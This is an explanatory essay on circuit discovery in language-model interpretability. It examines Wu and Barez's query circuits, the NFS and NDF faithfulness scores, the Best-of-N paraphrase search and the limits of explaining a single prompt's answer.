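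This part of the argument could weaken if researchers find circuits for many more tasks. Query circuits also cover less than the phrase "user prompts" suggests. Wu and Barez study only single-token outputs, such as the letter of an option, and they say that no existing circuit method has fully solved the problem of longer outputs, such as a three-paragraph reply to a doctor's open question. Still, their experiments include exam questions on subjects from astronomy to international law, which share a format but require very different knowledge.

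The sarcoidosis question shows why a larger collection of circuits might not be enough. A person would answer it by taking in the symptoms, recalling what can go wrong in patients with this disease, comparing the options, and choosing the matching letter. The model may not divide the work this way, but evidence suggests that it rarely does only one thing. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found several mechanisms running in parallel on almost every prompt they studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one pathway leads from his name to basketball, while another starts from the word "sport" and makes sports in general more likely answers.

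Perhaps researchers could combine circuits for several skills. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* reports a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using a dataset that was half addition and half finding objects in boxes. The circuit from this mixed dataset had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. One circuit can therefore contain the parts needed for two skills.

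However, each prompt in that dataset needed only one of the two skills, so the experiment doesn't show how skills combine within a prompt. The effects of edges don't just add up, so merging two edge lists may not produce a circuit that works. Someone would also have to find out which skills the model used on the sarcoidosis question before choosing circuits to merge, and that already requires studying the single prompt.

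### Whether the model used the known circuit

Researchers already have a circuit for the indirect-object task, so the task is a good test of whether such a circuit explains an individual answer. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, these circuits formed two groups, depending on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed more groups, and the grouping depended on the wording of the sentence.

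They also looked at the input to one of GPT-2 small's name mover heads in each group. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is "Kelly", the second name. Several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover head uses this mark to select that name. If the sentence repeats the second name instead of the first, this cue would point to the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A general circuit that lists this head without describing its input would fit both kinds of sentence, but it wouldn't show which cue the model used on a given prompt.

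Other studies found differences between whole circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits fell into two groups depending on the sentence template. The two groups had almost no edges in common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models, testing the circuit from each variant on the other. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one of the larger drops, a circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

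There is also evidence that models reuse many of the same components across prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied attention heads whose output can be read as words related to the task, such as "cities" when the model has to name a capital. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples. Makou and colleagues also found that circuits transferred well between prompts with common words and prompts with rare ones. A capability circuit is therefore often a reasonable first guess at how the model handles a new prompt.

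Researchers can test whether a known capability circuit explains an answer by running the circuit on that prompt and comparing its output with the model's. This doesn't require searching for a query circuit. If the known circuit fails the test, it can't be the whole explanation of the answer. Passing shows that it is sufficient for the answer, though it may not be necessary. Doubts about whether the model used the known circuit are therefore mainly a reason to test that circuit on single prompts. The case for searching for a query circuit is stronger when the known circuit fails or when no circuit is known.

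### What one case says about the next

The most serious objection comes partly from people who helped develop single-prompt methods. A joint review from August 2025 by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describes graphs made from one prompt as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. Such a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. It can show how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, the capital of Texas, but not how the model stores facts in general.

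A single trace can miss much of how a model does addition. In their review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. But graphs of the same task showed what looked like entries in a lookup table for different combinations of numbers. They attribute this partly to the sparse features used to draw the graphs, since training those features doesn't preserve the geometry of the model's activations. They add that researchers often discover such general structure by studying many related prompts together.

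Defenders of single-prompt explanation can accept all of this, because they argue only that some explanations must start from one prompt. The review itself proposes merging graphs from several prompts, and there is some evidence that the graphs have enough in common for this to work. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models come to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each. The graphs differed in many details, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared in them 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. In image models, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) compared explanations from two separate sets of images on which the model showed the same behaviour. The most frequent explanations were usually the same in both sets.

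These results make it plausible that one case is informative about others, but the researchers had to examine many to find that out. Someone with only one trace can't tell which parts of it would recur in other cases.

### Choosing the case

A single case can also mislead because of how researchers chose it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say that their methods gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are a biased sample. If the computations that are easy to trace differ from the rest, successful traces give a distorted picture of the model.

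One remedy is to select prompts by a fixed rule. Wu and Barez did this in a case study of gender bias in GPT-2 small. They used the first prompt in a dataset for which the model strongly favoured "he" over "she" and a 100-edge circuit closely reproduced that preference. The first condition only ensures that there is a bias to explain, but the second excludes prompts on which the method failed, so the example can't show how often the method works.

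The patient determines the clinician's prompt. This removes the risk of picking a convenient example, but it also means the clinician cannot move on to another prompt if the tracing fails.

### Naming the parts

Even when tracing succeeds, a single prompt is weak evidence of what a component does. A head that is active on the sarcoidosis question might respond to diseases, to exam questions or to any long word. Researchers have to look at other texts to tell which. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues labelled their sparse features by inspecting passages in which each feature was active.

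Franco and colleagues automated a similar process for the signals that pass between components. For each signal, they collected passages from a large text corpus in which it was strong, asked a language model for a short description, and checked whether that description fitted those passages better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. They call these descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive because a language model also judged how well they fitted.

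A readable explanation of one answer therefore needs evidence from many texts, since most of its parts would be unnamed if researchers used only the single prompt. This doesn't make it a capability circuit, because the single prompt determines which parts belong in the explanation and the other texts help to describe them. Those texts can come from any general corpus and needn't call for the same skill. Once researchers have a label, they can reuse it.

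### What a clinician would learn about the sarcoidosis answer

Wu and Barez show the sarcoidosis circuit only as a simplified drawing, but their other experiments suggest what a full list of its edges would look like. For exam questions of this type, they highlight circuits with 5,000 edges. One edge might run from head 12 in layer 6 to head 3 in layer 7. They acknowledge that even hundreds of edges are hard for people to inspect.

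The clinician would learn that a small part of the model is enough to keep A as the most likely answer, since 0.56 is more than half. How much of the model's preference the circuit accounts for also depends on the probability of A on the corrupted prompt. If that probability were 0.25, the circuit would recover (0.56 − 0.25) / (0.81 − 0.25), or 55%, of the increase from 0.25 to 0.81. If it were 0.50, the circuit would recover only 19% of the increase.

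The corrupted prompt also determines what the circuit explains. For exam questions, Wu and Barez keep the options and replace the rest of the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The resulting edges reflect how the model relates the case description to the options. If the corrupted prompt instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers, the edges would mostly reflect how the model matches labels, and the clinician would learn almost nothing about the diagnosis.

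Replacing the whole case description removes the disease, the symptoms and the patient's age together, so the circuit doesn't separate their effects. The list of edges doesn't separate them either, because Wu and Barez's graph has one node for each head, not one for each head at each word. The clinician can't tell whether an edge carries information from "sarcoidosis" or from "weight-bearing". An easier way to find out whether the disease mattered would be to replace its name with another disease's name, run the model again, and see whether the probability of A falls.

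A different search method might also produce a different list. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with the RelP scoring rule on the same tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, measured as the share of components in either circuit that were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A component that a clinician took to be important could therefore be on the list because of the method chosen.

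Labels describing what each component carries would make the circuit more useful. In the gender-bias case study, Wu and Barez traced the prompt "The doctor said that" and used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that split activations into sparse features, to describe what passes through the circuit. Early components mostly carried features about doctors and medicine, and features about men became more prominent in the middle layers. The researchers had to read the feature descriptions by hand, and there were gaps. One late MLP block had features about women, but they saw none in the two components that feed it within the circuit, so either the circuit was missing a source of those features or the labels had failed to identify them.

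For the sarcoidosis answer, the clinician would want to know whether the model connected the disease with steroids, and steroids with hip damage. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar intermediate step in another medical prompt, where the model internally represented preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, before choosing which symptom to ask about. But they warn that such a case does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

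Even a trace with a named step for steroids would not show how the model weighs the evidence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that graphs of this kind show how strongly one part of the model influenced another, but not the function that relates them. The clinician might see that "sarcoidosis" contributed strongly to option A and still not know whether the model would give the same answer for a patient who had never taken steroids.

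## What a query circuit is and how its faithfulness is scored

Wu and Barez (first released September 2025; published at ICML 2026) define query circuit discovery as a search problem. Given a prompt $q$ and an edge budget $N$, the aim is to find a faithful circuit $C_q$ of $N$ edges that captures the mechanisms by which the model answers $q$. The edges must belong to the original model, not to a replacement trained to imitate it.

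The definition sets no minimum faithfulness. Wu and Barez call the result of a search a query circuit even when it scores zero, so a query circuit doesn't necessarily explain the answer. The scores only compare the circuit's output with the model's, so they can't fully test whether the circuit "captures the mechanisms."

### A dataset of one

A query circuit formally resembles a capability circuit whose dataset $D$ contains one prompt, and EAP-IG runs without modification. But scores from a single prompt aren't averaged, so an edge whose effects would cancel over a dataset keeps its full score. Noise isn't averaged out either, and Wu and Barez point out that an edge carrying irrelevant information can still score high on one prompt.

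No further prompts belong to the definition either. If a capability circuit for indirect objects fails on a new sentence of the same kind, the failure counts against it. A query circuit for the sentence about Mary and John involves no claim about other sentences, so a failure on a paraphrase doesn't refute it. The narrower claim comes at a cost. Researchers can find a capability circuit on some prompts and test it on others, but they score a query circuit on the same prompt they used to choose its edges. (Wu and Barez do use paraphrases in their search, but the score depends only on the original prompt and its corrupted version.)

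A dataset comes back in when Wu and Barez compare search methods. They find a separate circuit for every prompt, compute its faithfulness $F$, and average the results:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D} F(C_q)$$

This average describes how well the method does on a typical prompt and is not the score of any single circuit. For query circuits, researchers divide for each prompt and then average, whereas for a capability circuit they average the outputs before dividing. One prompt with a very small denominator can therefore dominate the query-circuit average.

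### The corrupted prompt as the contrast

Patching traces only the difference between two runs, so a query circuit explains why the output on $q$ differs from the output on a corrupted prompt $q'$. It can omit any computation the two runs share.

For the arithmetic prompt "41+260+303+48+87=", Wu and Barez use another sum of five numbers, "11+52+23+18+6=", as the corrupted prompt. Because both prompts are sums, the circuit can leave out edges that only carry the information that the prompt is a sum, and it covers what depends on the particular numbers.

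Multiple-choice questions can be altered in more ways. One of the astronomy questions asks what is true of a type-Ia supernova, and the first option is that this type occurs in binary systems. As with the sarcoidosis question, Wu and Barez replace the stem with a generic question and keep the options. The prompt still contains four statements about supernovae and requires a letter as the answer, but it no longer specifies the type of supernova. The circuit should then contain the edges that connect the stem with the options, including those that retrieve the relevant fact.

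If the corrupted prompt instead keeps the stem and relabels the options with numbers, the model can connect "type-Ia" with "binary systems" in both runs, so the edges that make this connection can be left out of the circuit. The clean prompt and the model's answer are the same as before, but the circuit now mostly explains why the model outputs "A" and not "1".

Wu and Barez attribute the relabelling approach to the MIB benchmark. Mueller and colleagues, who built the benchmark, describe a wider set of corrupted prompts, some of which change the labels or order of the options, while others change the meaning. They agree that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. They note that if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object.

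Mueller and colleagues add that the output score also defines the task. In their main experiments on multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez use the logit of the option marked correct in the answer key minus the average logit of the incorrect options. When the model gets a question wrong, this score still measures its preference for the correct option, although the user would be asking about the incorrect option it chose.

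### The two formulas

For a single prompt, the Normalized Faithfulness Score becomes

$$\mathrm{NFS}(C_q) = \frac{L(C_q(q)) - L(M(q'))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}$$

NFS is how far the circuit moves the score from its corrupted-prompt value, divided by $g$, the gap between the model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. NFS can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Wu and Barez propose Normalized Deviation Faithfulness as a replacement:

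$$\mathrm{NDF}(C_q) = 1 - \min\left(\frac{|L(C_q(q)) - L(M(q))|}{|g|},\, 1\right)$$

The numerator is now the distance between the circuit's score and the model's score on the clean prompt, so overshooting is penalized as much as falling short by the same amount. A circuit gets 1 if it matches the model exactly and 0 if its error is at least as large as the gap.

### Three marketing questions

Wu and Barez use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to compare the formulas on three marketing questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For this example, $L$ is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the other three.

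| Question | Edges in circuit | Model, clean | Model, corrupted | Circuit | NFS | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The table gives the model's and the circuit's scores to two decimal places, so recomputing NFS and NDF from them gives slightly different results.

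On question 1, the gap is −0.04 − (−0.16) = 0.12, and the circuit moves the score by 0.10 − (−0.16) = 0.26. NFS is 0.26 / 0.12 = 2.17, close to the published 2.15. The circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.14, which is more than the gap, so NDF is 0. The model's negative score on the clean prompt means it gave the right option less probability than the average wrong one, so at least one wrong option was more likely than the right one. The circuit's positive score means it favored the right option over the average wrong one.

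On question 2, the gap is 0.17 − 0.39 = −0.22 and the circuit's change is 0.09 − 0.39 = −0.30, so NFS is −0.30 / −0.22 = 1.36 (published value 1.32). The circuit's score is 0.08 below the model's, so NDF is 1 − 0.08 / 0.22 = 0.64 (published value 0.68).

On question 3, the gap is 0.43 and the circuit moves 0.66 in the wrong direction, so NFS is −1.53 (the published value is −1.57). The circuit's score is 1.09 below the full model's, and NDF is 0. The model scores 0.53 without the question, which Wu and Barez suggest may come from a bias towards options in certain positions. Even a perfect circuit for this contrast would explain only the rise from 0.53 to 0.96, leaving more than half of the model's preference for the right option unexplained.

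### One measurement, folded and clipped

NDF contains no information that NFS lacks. Subtracting NFS from 1 cancels the corrupted score in the numerator:

$$1 - \mathrm{NFS}(C_q) = \frac{L(M(q)) - L(C_q(q))}{g}$$

The absolute value of the right-hand side is the fraction inside the definition of NDF, so

$$\mathrm{NDF}(C_q) = 1 - \min\big(|1 - \mathrm{NFS}(C_q)|,\, 1\big)$$

NDF equals NFS when NFS is between 0 and 1. When NFS is between 1 and 2, NDF is 2 − NFS, so question 2's NFS of 1.32 gives an NDF of 0.68. For any other NFS, NDF is 0.

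The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because an NDF of 0.68 can belong to a circuit that falls short of the model or to one that overshoots. Circuits that score 0 can differ even more. The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both score 0, but the first was off by 0.14, while the second turned near-certainty about the right option into a slight preference against it.

Wu and Barez derived NDF from the circuit-model distance (CMD), which Mueller and colleagues use to compare search methods. CMD is the area between the NFS curve and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. NDF takes the distance $|1 - \mathrm{NFS}|$ at one size, caps it at 1 and subtracts the result from 1, so higher is better. Mueller and colleagues left CMD unbounded because they can't predict its best and worst values in a realistic network and because any bound would discard information.

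Arad and colleagues describe CMD as measuring whether a circuit favors the correct answer as strongly as the full model does, and they distinguish it from a companion measure that rewards circuits for performing well on the task. NDF has the same aim as CMD, which makes sense for explaining single answers, since a circuit that corrects the model's mistake doesn't explain why the model made it.

Question 2 shows why this isn't the same as recovering performance. The model preferred the right option more strongly when the question was hidden (0.39) than when it was visible (0.17). The circuit reproduces this drop and slightly exaggerates it. That deserves some credit, but saying the circuit recovers 68% of the model's performance would be misleading. It needs about 65% of the model's edges to get this close.

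Such reversals were very rare in the templated tasks that *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examines. Researchers design those tasks so that the cue helps, but nobody designs ordinary exam questions that way. NDF ignores the sign of the gap, so readers need the underlying scores to see whether the question helped or hurt.

### What clipping does for averages

The average NFS of the three marketing circuits is (2.15 + 1.32 − 1.57) / 3 = 0.63. That looks respectable, although two of the circuits are badly wrong and their errors partly cancel. The average NDF is 0.23. (The circuits have different sizes, so these averages are only an illustration.)

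The same problem affects whole datasets. Wu and Barez found that average NFS on 152 astronomy questions fluctuated widely as the edge budget grew, so it couldn't show when circuits began to reproduce the model's behaviour. On indirect-object prompts, the average mostly stayed between 0 and 1. One question can change the average NFS of 152 questions by any amount, but it changes the average NDF always by less than 0.01.

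Any score confined to a fixed range would have this advantage, so stable averages don't show that NDF identifies better explanations. Wu and Barez provide separate evidence using prompts where GPT-2 small shows a strong gender bias. They found ten circuits for each prompt and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. They used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in each prompt's best and worst circuits, and set those features to zero in turn. Removing the features from the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

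This result suggests that circuits whose output is closer to the model's also contain more of the features that drive the answer. But the effect on probability was small. The bias started at 0.54 and fell by 0.06 with the best circuits and 0.01 with the worst. The experiment also gives no reason to prefer NDF to NFS on a single prompt, because ranking circuits by how close their NFS is to 1 gives the same order, except for ties at an NDF of 0. Every prompt produced a strong preference, so the clean and corrupted scores were probably far apart, which is the easy case for either formula.

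### When the gap is small

NDF still divides by the gap, so when the gap is small, a slight difference in a circuit's score can change its NDF a lot, even with clipping. Suppose the model scores 0.50 on the clean prompt and 0.48 on the corrupted one. A circuit that scores 0.50 gets an NDF of 1, one that scores 0.51 gets 0.5, and one that scores 0.52 gets 0, although all three behave almost identically. These jumps may not matter in an average over many prompts, but a person who wants one answer explained has only one score to rely on.

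*Demystifying Variance* examines this problem using $|1 - \mathrm{NFS}|$, the same quantity that NDF clips. In one experiment, the researchers found a separate circuit for each of many subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, with a target of 826 edges. Most circuits had small errors relative to the gap, but one error was about 20 times the gap. The largest relative errors usually occurred on prompts with a gap near zero. Absolute errors, which aren't divided by the gap, tended to be larger on prompts with larger gaps. The paper concludes that comparing these scores between prompts can't show which circuit better reproduces the model.

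Division is only part of the cause. The researchers also found that when the gap is larger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the minor edges contribute only a little more. On a prompt with a small gap, the minor edges make up a larger share of the total contribution, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges leaves out a larger share too, even if the search ranked the edges well.

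The paper calls this variation largely benign because the circuit's output stays close to the model's in absolute terms. That closeness is less reassuring about the explanation. If the gap between the two prompts is 0.02 and the circuit is off by 0.02, the circuit may have accounted for none of the gap, although there was hardly any gap to explain. A researcher would do better to choose a corrupted prompt that changes the answer more.

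One could also report the error without dividing by the gap, as $|L(C_q(q)) - L(M(q))|$. This keeps the value from becoming very large when the gap is small, but it also makes an empty circuit look excellent in those cases. In the example above, its error would be only 0.02. The undivided error is most useful alongside NDF and the gap, because together they distinguish a circuit that fails badly from a prompt with little to explain.

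Measured faithfulness can also change sharply with circuit size. For the prompt with the extreme error, a circuit of just 31 edges had a relative error of 0.267, which corresponds to an NDF of 0.73. With more edges, the error rose to around 80 times the gap. Someone who had stopped at 31 edges would have reported a small and fairly faithful circuit. The paper attributes such swings to testing the model's behaviour on a single input. With only one number to match, a circuit can come close because its errors happen to cancel, and adding edges can undo the cancellation.

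The researchers address this by giving each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger size. The 31-edge circuit would fail this stricter test. Wu and Barez don't apply it to their query circuits, but it would help distinguish matches that persist at larger sizes from those that occur by chance.

### What an average NDF of 0.6 means

Wu and Barez report that query circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, reach an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU questions. They describe this as recovering roughly 60% of the model's performance on a question. NDF doesn't count answers, so this figure doesn't mean that the circuits preserve 60% of the model's answers.

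An average NDF of 0.6 could mean that every circuit scores 0.6, or that 60% of them match the model perfectly and the rest score 0. In the first case, the circuits might preserve nearly all the answers. For example, if the model's logit difference is 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, a circuit with a logit difference of 3 has an NDF of 0.6 and may well choose the same option as the model. A circuit with a logit difference of 10 has an NDF of 0, even though it favors the right option more strongly than the model does.

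A high NDF doesn't guarantee that the circuit gives the same answer as the model either, because the output score averages the logits of the incorrect options. Suppose the model gives the correct option a logit of 2 and each of the other three a logit of 0. A circuit also gives the correct option a logit of 2, but gives the others 3, −1 and −2. The incorrect options still average 0, so the output score is 2 in both cases and the circuit's NDF is 1, even though its top option is wrong.

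The baseline for the 0.6 is above zero. Wu and Barez found that randomly chosen circuits had an average NDF of around 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, as did the edges left after removing a query circuit. They explain that the model spreads its logits over the option labels on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so even a poor circuit's score sometimes differs from the model's by less than the gap. Clipping can also raise the baseline. For example, three useless circuits with NFS values of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 have an average NFS of 0, but their NDF values are 0, 0 and 0.4, which average 0.13.

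Measuring how many answers the circuits preserve requires counting how often a circuit's top option matches the model's. Haklay and colleagues do this for capability circuits with their "hard faithfulness" measure, which would work equally well for query circuits. Hard faithfulness would miss changes in how strongly the model prefers its answer, which NDF detects, so it is best to report both.

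## Finding a query circuit by trying paraphrases

Wu and Barez obtained the average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU questions with a search they call Best-of-N sampling. The search builds ten circuits for each question and keeps the one whose output score is closest to the model's. They developed it because methods designed for datasets did poorly when given only one prompt.

### Why dataset methods do worse on one prompt

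Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients for part of the problem, because a search on one prompt can't average the noise away.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much an edge's score varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. For exact scores, found by patching each edge individually, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. For EAP's gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, a score from one prompt can easily be near zero or twice the average, while an average over 1,000 prompts is typically off by about 3%.

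The exact effects contain no estimation error, so they vary because the same edge matters more on some prompts than on others. Averaging removes this variation along with the noise. That suits a capability circuit, but a query circuit should include whatever is specific to its prompt.

Wu and Barez tried up to 1,000 blends in EAP-IG on astronomy questions and saw no improvement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes an error that extra blends can't remove. EAP-IG gives the gradient at each blend equal weight, even if the activation moves a lot between some blends and very little between others. Suppose an activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the output rises by the same amount in the first and last stages but doesn't change in the middle one. The true contribution is 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient (2/3) by the total rise (5/3) and gets 1.11,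 which would rank this edge above one that really contributes 1. The paper proposes CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that stage. CEAP's circuits changed less when the researchers resampled the data, but they weren't consistently more faithful.

Wu and Barez also attribute the problem to scoring each edge separately, although edges act together. For example, one edge might raise the logit difference by 2.0 and another lower it by 1.9. If the budget leaves room for only the first, the circuit overshoots, even though both scores were correct. Edges can also change each other's effects, and Wu and Barez note that accounting fully for such combinations is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large graphs.

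### Two demonstrations

Wu and Barez first compared query circuits with a capability circuit on indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small. With 1,000 edges, about 3% of the model, the query circuits recovered an average of less than 50% of the model's performance on their prompts. A capability circuit of the same size recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the whole dataset.

These percentages aren't fully comparable because the 65% is an overall figure for the dataset. Scoring the capability circuit on each prompt separately and then averaging the scores would give a fairer comparison.

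The problem was much worse on 152 astronomy questions from MMLU. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the model's edges, before its circuits beat randomly chosen ones. Either the model needs a large share of its edges to answer such questions, or EAP-IG chooses the wrong edges. A small circuit that reproduced the model's output would show that EAP-IG chooses the wrong ones.

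### Best-of-N sampling

Wu and Barez got the idea from an indirect-object prompt for which EAP-IG found an unfaithful circuit. Small circuits found from other prompts did reproduce the model's output on this one. They concluded that EAP-IG's scores roughly separate important edges from trivial ones but aren't precise enough to pick a set that works. Scores from a slightly different prompt follow a similar pattern but change which edges are selected. Wu and Barez compare the search to a lottery in which each list of scores is a ticket.

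For a prompt $q$ and an edge budget, the procedure is:

1. Produce paraphrases of $q$, usually nine.
2. Run EAP-IG separately on $q$ and on each paraphrase, which gives ten lists of edge scores.
3. Build one circuit from each list by taking the highest-scoring edges until the budget runs out.
4. Run all ten circuits on $q$ itself and compute the NDF of each.
5. Keep the circuit with the highest NDF.

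For example, the search might use three paraphrases of the question about type-Ia supernovae instead of nine. If the circuit from the original wording has an NDF of 0.15 and those from the paraphrases have 0.62, 0.30 and 0, the search returns the circuit with 0.62 as the query circuit for the original question, even though its edge scores came from a paraphrase.

In step 3, Wu and Barez take the top edges without the backward construction that prevents disconnected fragments. The two methods gave similar results on three templated tasks with GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the backward construction took about 24 seconds for a circuit of 10,000 edges and 12 minutes for one of 300,000, while selecting the top edges took less than 0.1 seconds.

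### What counts as a paraphrase

For exam questions, GPT-4o rewrote the question and kept the answer options unchanged. For arithmetic, Wu and Barez changed the order of the numbers, so "41+260+303+48+87=" might become "87+41+48+303+260=". A sum of two numbers has only one other order, so such prompts gave only two candidate circuits.

For indirect-object prompts, Wu and Barez used nine other prompts drawn at random from the dataset as "paraphrases". They justify this by saying that every prompt in the dataset is a word-swapped variant of another, but swapping the names changes both the meaning and the correct answer. The circuit reported for a prompt about Amy and Laura may therefore come entirely from edge scores for a prompt about Mary and John. On this task, Best-of-N sampling tests whether a circuit from one example of a skill works on another, which is close to searching for a capability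 circuit.

Circuits don't always transfer in this way. *Demystifying Variance* gives an example from subject–verb agreement, where the score is the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the incorrect ones. On a prompt about teachers and parents, GPT-2 small scored 0.12, and the circuit found from that prompt scored 0.07. A circuit found from a prompt about senators scored −0.22 on the same prompt, so it favoured the wrong verb forms. Best-of-N sampling tests every circuit on the original prompt, so it would discard this one.

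### Faster variants for other circuit sizes

The edge scores don't depend on the budget, so the search computes them only once per prompt. It still has to run ten circuits for every size a researcher wants to try. Wu and Barez offer two shortcuts that reuse circuits from earlier searches without running the model again.

Interpolated Best-of-N (iBoN) builds a circuit whose size falls between those of two existing circuits. To make a circuit of 3,500 edges from circuits of 2,000 and 5,000, it keeps the 2,000 edges and adds the 1,500 highest-scoring edges that appear only in the larger circuit. BoN-CSM (for "constraint-adaptive score matrix") pools the edges of all the existing circuits. It ranks each edge by the size of the smallest circuit that contains it, smallest first, then by its score, and takes edges from the top. The two methods can give different results because the existing circuits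 may come from different paraphrases, so a smaller circuit can contain edges that a larger one lacks.

Both variants scored lower than the full search but clearly higher than the methods that build one circuit without selection. Neither variant checks its new circuits against the model's output before returning them. If the winning circuits matched the model only because their errors happened to cancel, adding edges would probably disrupt the match. The variants' results are therefore mild evidence against that explanation.

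### Results

Wu and Barez tested the search on GPT-2 small with 1,000 indirect-object prompts, and on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 500 additions, 500 multiplications, 1,172 ARC Challenge questions and 1,595 questions from nine MMLU subjects. They compared the search with EAP-IG on the original prompt alone, and with EAP-IG scores averaged over the prompt and its paraphrases.

On MMLU, the search needed 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model's edges) to reach an average NDF of about 0.6. EAP-IG on the original prompt alone needed about 200,000 (51.7%). Small sets of edges can therefore come fairly close to the model's output score on ordinary exam questions, but EAP-IG on the original prompt did not find them.

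The search also worked on larger models, though less well. Wu and Barez tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiplication and astronomy. Circuits with 5,000 of the model's edges, only 0.3% of the total, reached an average NDF of 0.4. EAP-IG on one prompt didn't reach that level even with 300,000 edges.

Averaging the scores over the prompt and its paraphrases did no better than using the prompt alone. This is some evidence against the explanation based on gradient noise, because averaging over ten wordings would shrink the errors by a factor of about three if they were independent. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging also lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. The wordings may also share much of their noise. In addition, averaging produces only one circuit, while Best-of-N sampling chooses among ten.

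The extra attempts take time. Wu and Barez give these averages for finding and testing a circuit on the astronomy questions:

| Method | Setting | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 20 blends | 9.5 |
| EAP-IG | 500 blends | 120.2 |
| EAP-IG | 1,000 blends | 237.5 |
| Best-of-N | 1 paraphrase | 25.4 |
| Best-of-N | 4 paraphrases | 66.0 |
| Best-of-N | 9 paraphrases | 132.0 |

Using nine paraphrases took slightly more computation than using 500 blends, but gave much better circuits than even 1,000 blends did. ACDC, which patches edges one at a time, took about five hours on one indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 Large.

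Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, requires neither patching nor choosing among candidates. It extracts a circuit from a single run of the model by tracing what caused each attention head to attend where it did. This makes it an alternative for explaining why information moved between words, but it doesn't look for the smallest set of edges that reproduces an output score.

### The winner's score

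Best-of-N sampling picks the circuit with the highest NDF on a prompt, and Wu and Barez report that same NDF as the result, without testing the circuit on anything held out from the selection. The candidates always include the original prompt's own circuit, so at any given size the search can't score lower than EAP-IG on that prompt. Adding paraphrases can't lower the score either, so only the size of the improvement is informative.

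Chance alone can make the best of ten candidates look good. If each independently had a 10% chance of reaching an NDF of 0.6 by luck, at least one would reach it about 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Real candidates resemble one another, so the probability would be lower, but the best score would still overstate how well a typical candidate does.

Researchers who study capability circuits usually guard against this by testing circuits on separate prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts circuits from 1,000 prompts and tests them on 200 others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes the usual standard as a faithfulness of at least 80% on a held-out test set.

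*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that when many explanations fit the same data, the chance of finding a spurious one grows with the number of possible explanations. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper recommends repeating an interpretability analysis on a network with random weights. For query circuits, this would mean running the whole search, including the choice among ten candidates, on a randomised copy of the model.

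Wu and Barez have a partial defence. Their search tries only ten of the enormous number of possible 5,000-edge circuits. The best circuit's NDF also directly measures how close it comes to the model's score on that prompt. Showing only that a small set of edges can reproduce the score doesn't require a second prompt.

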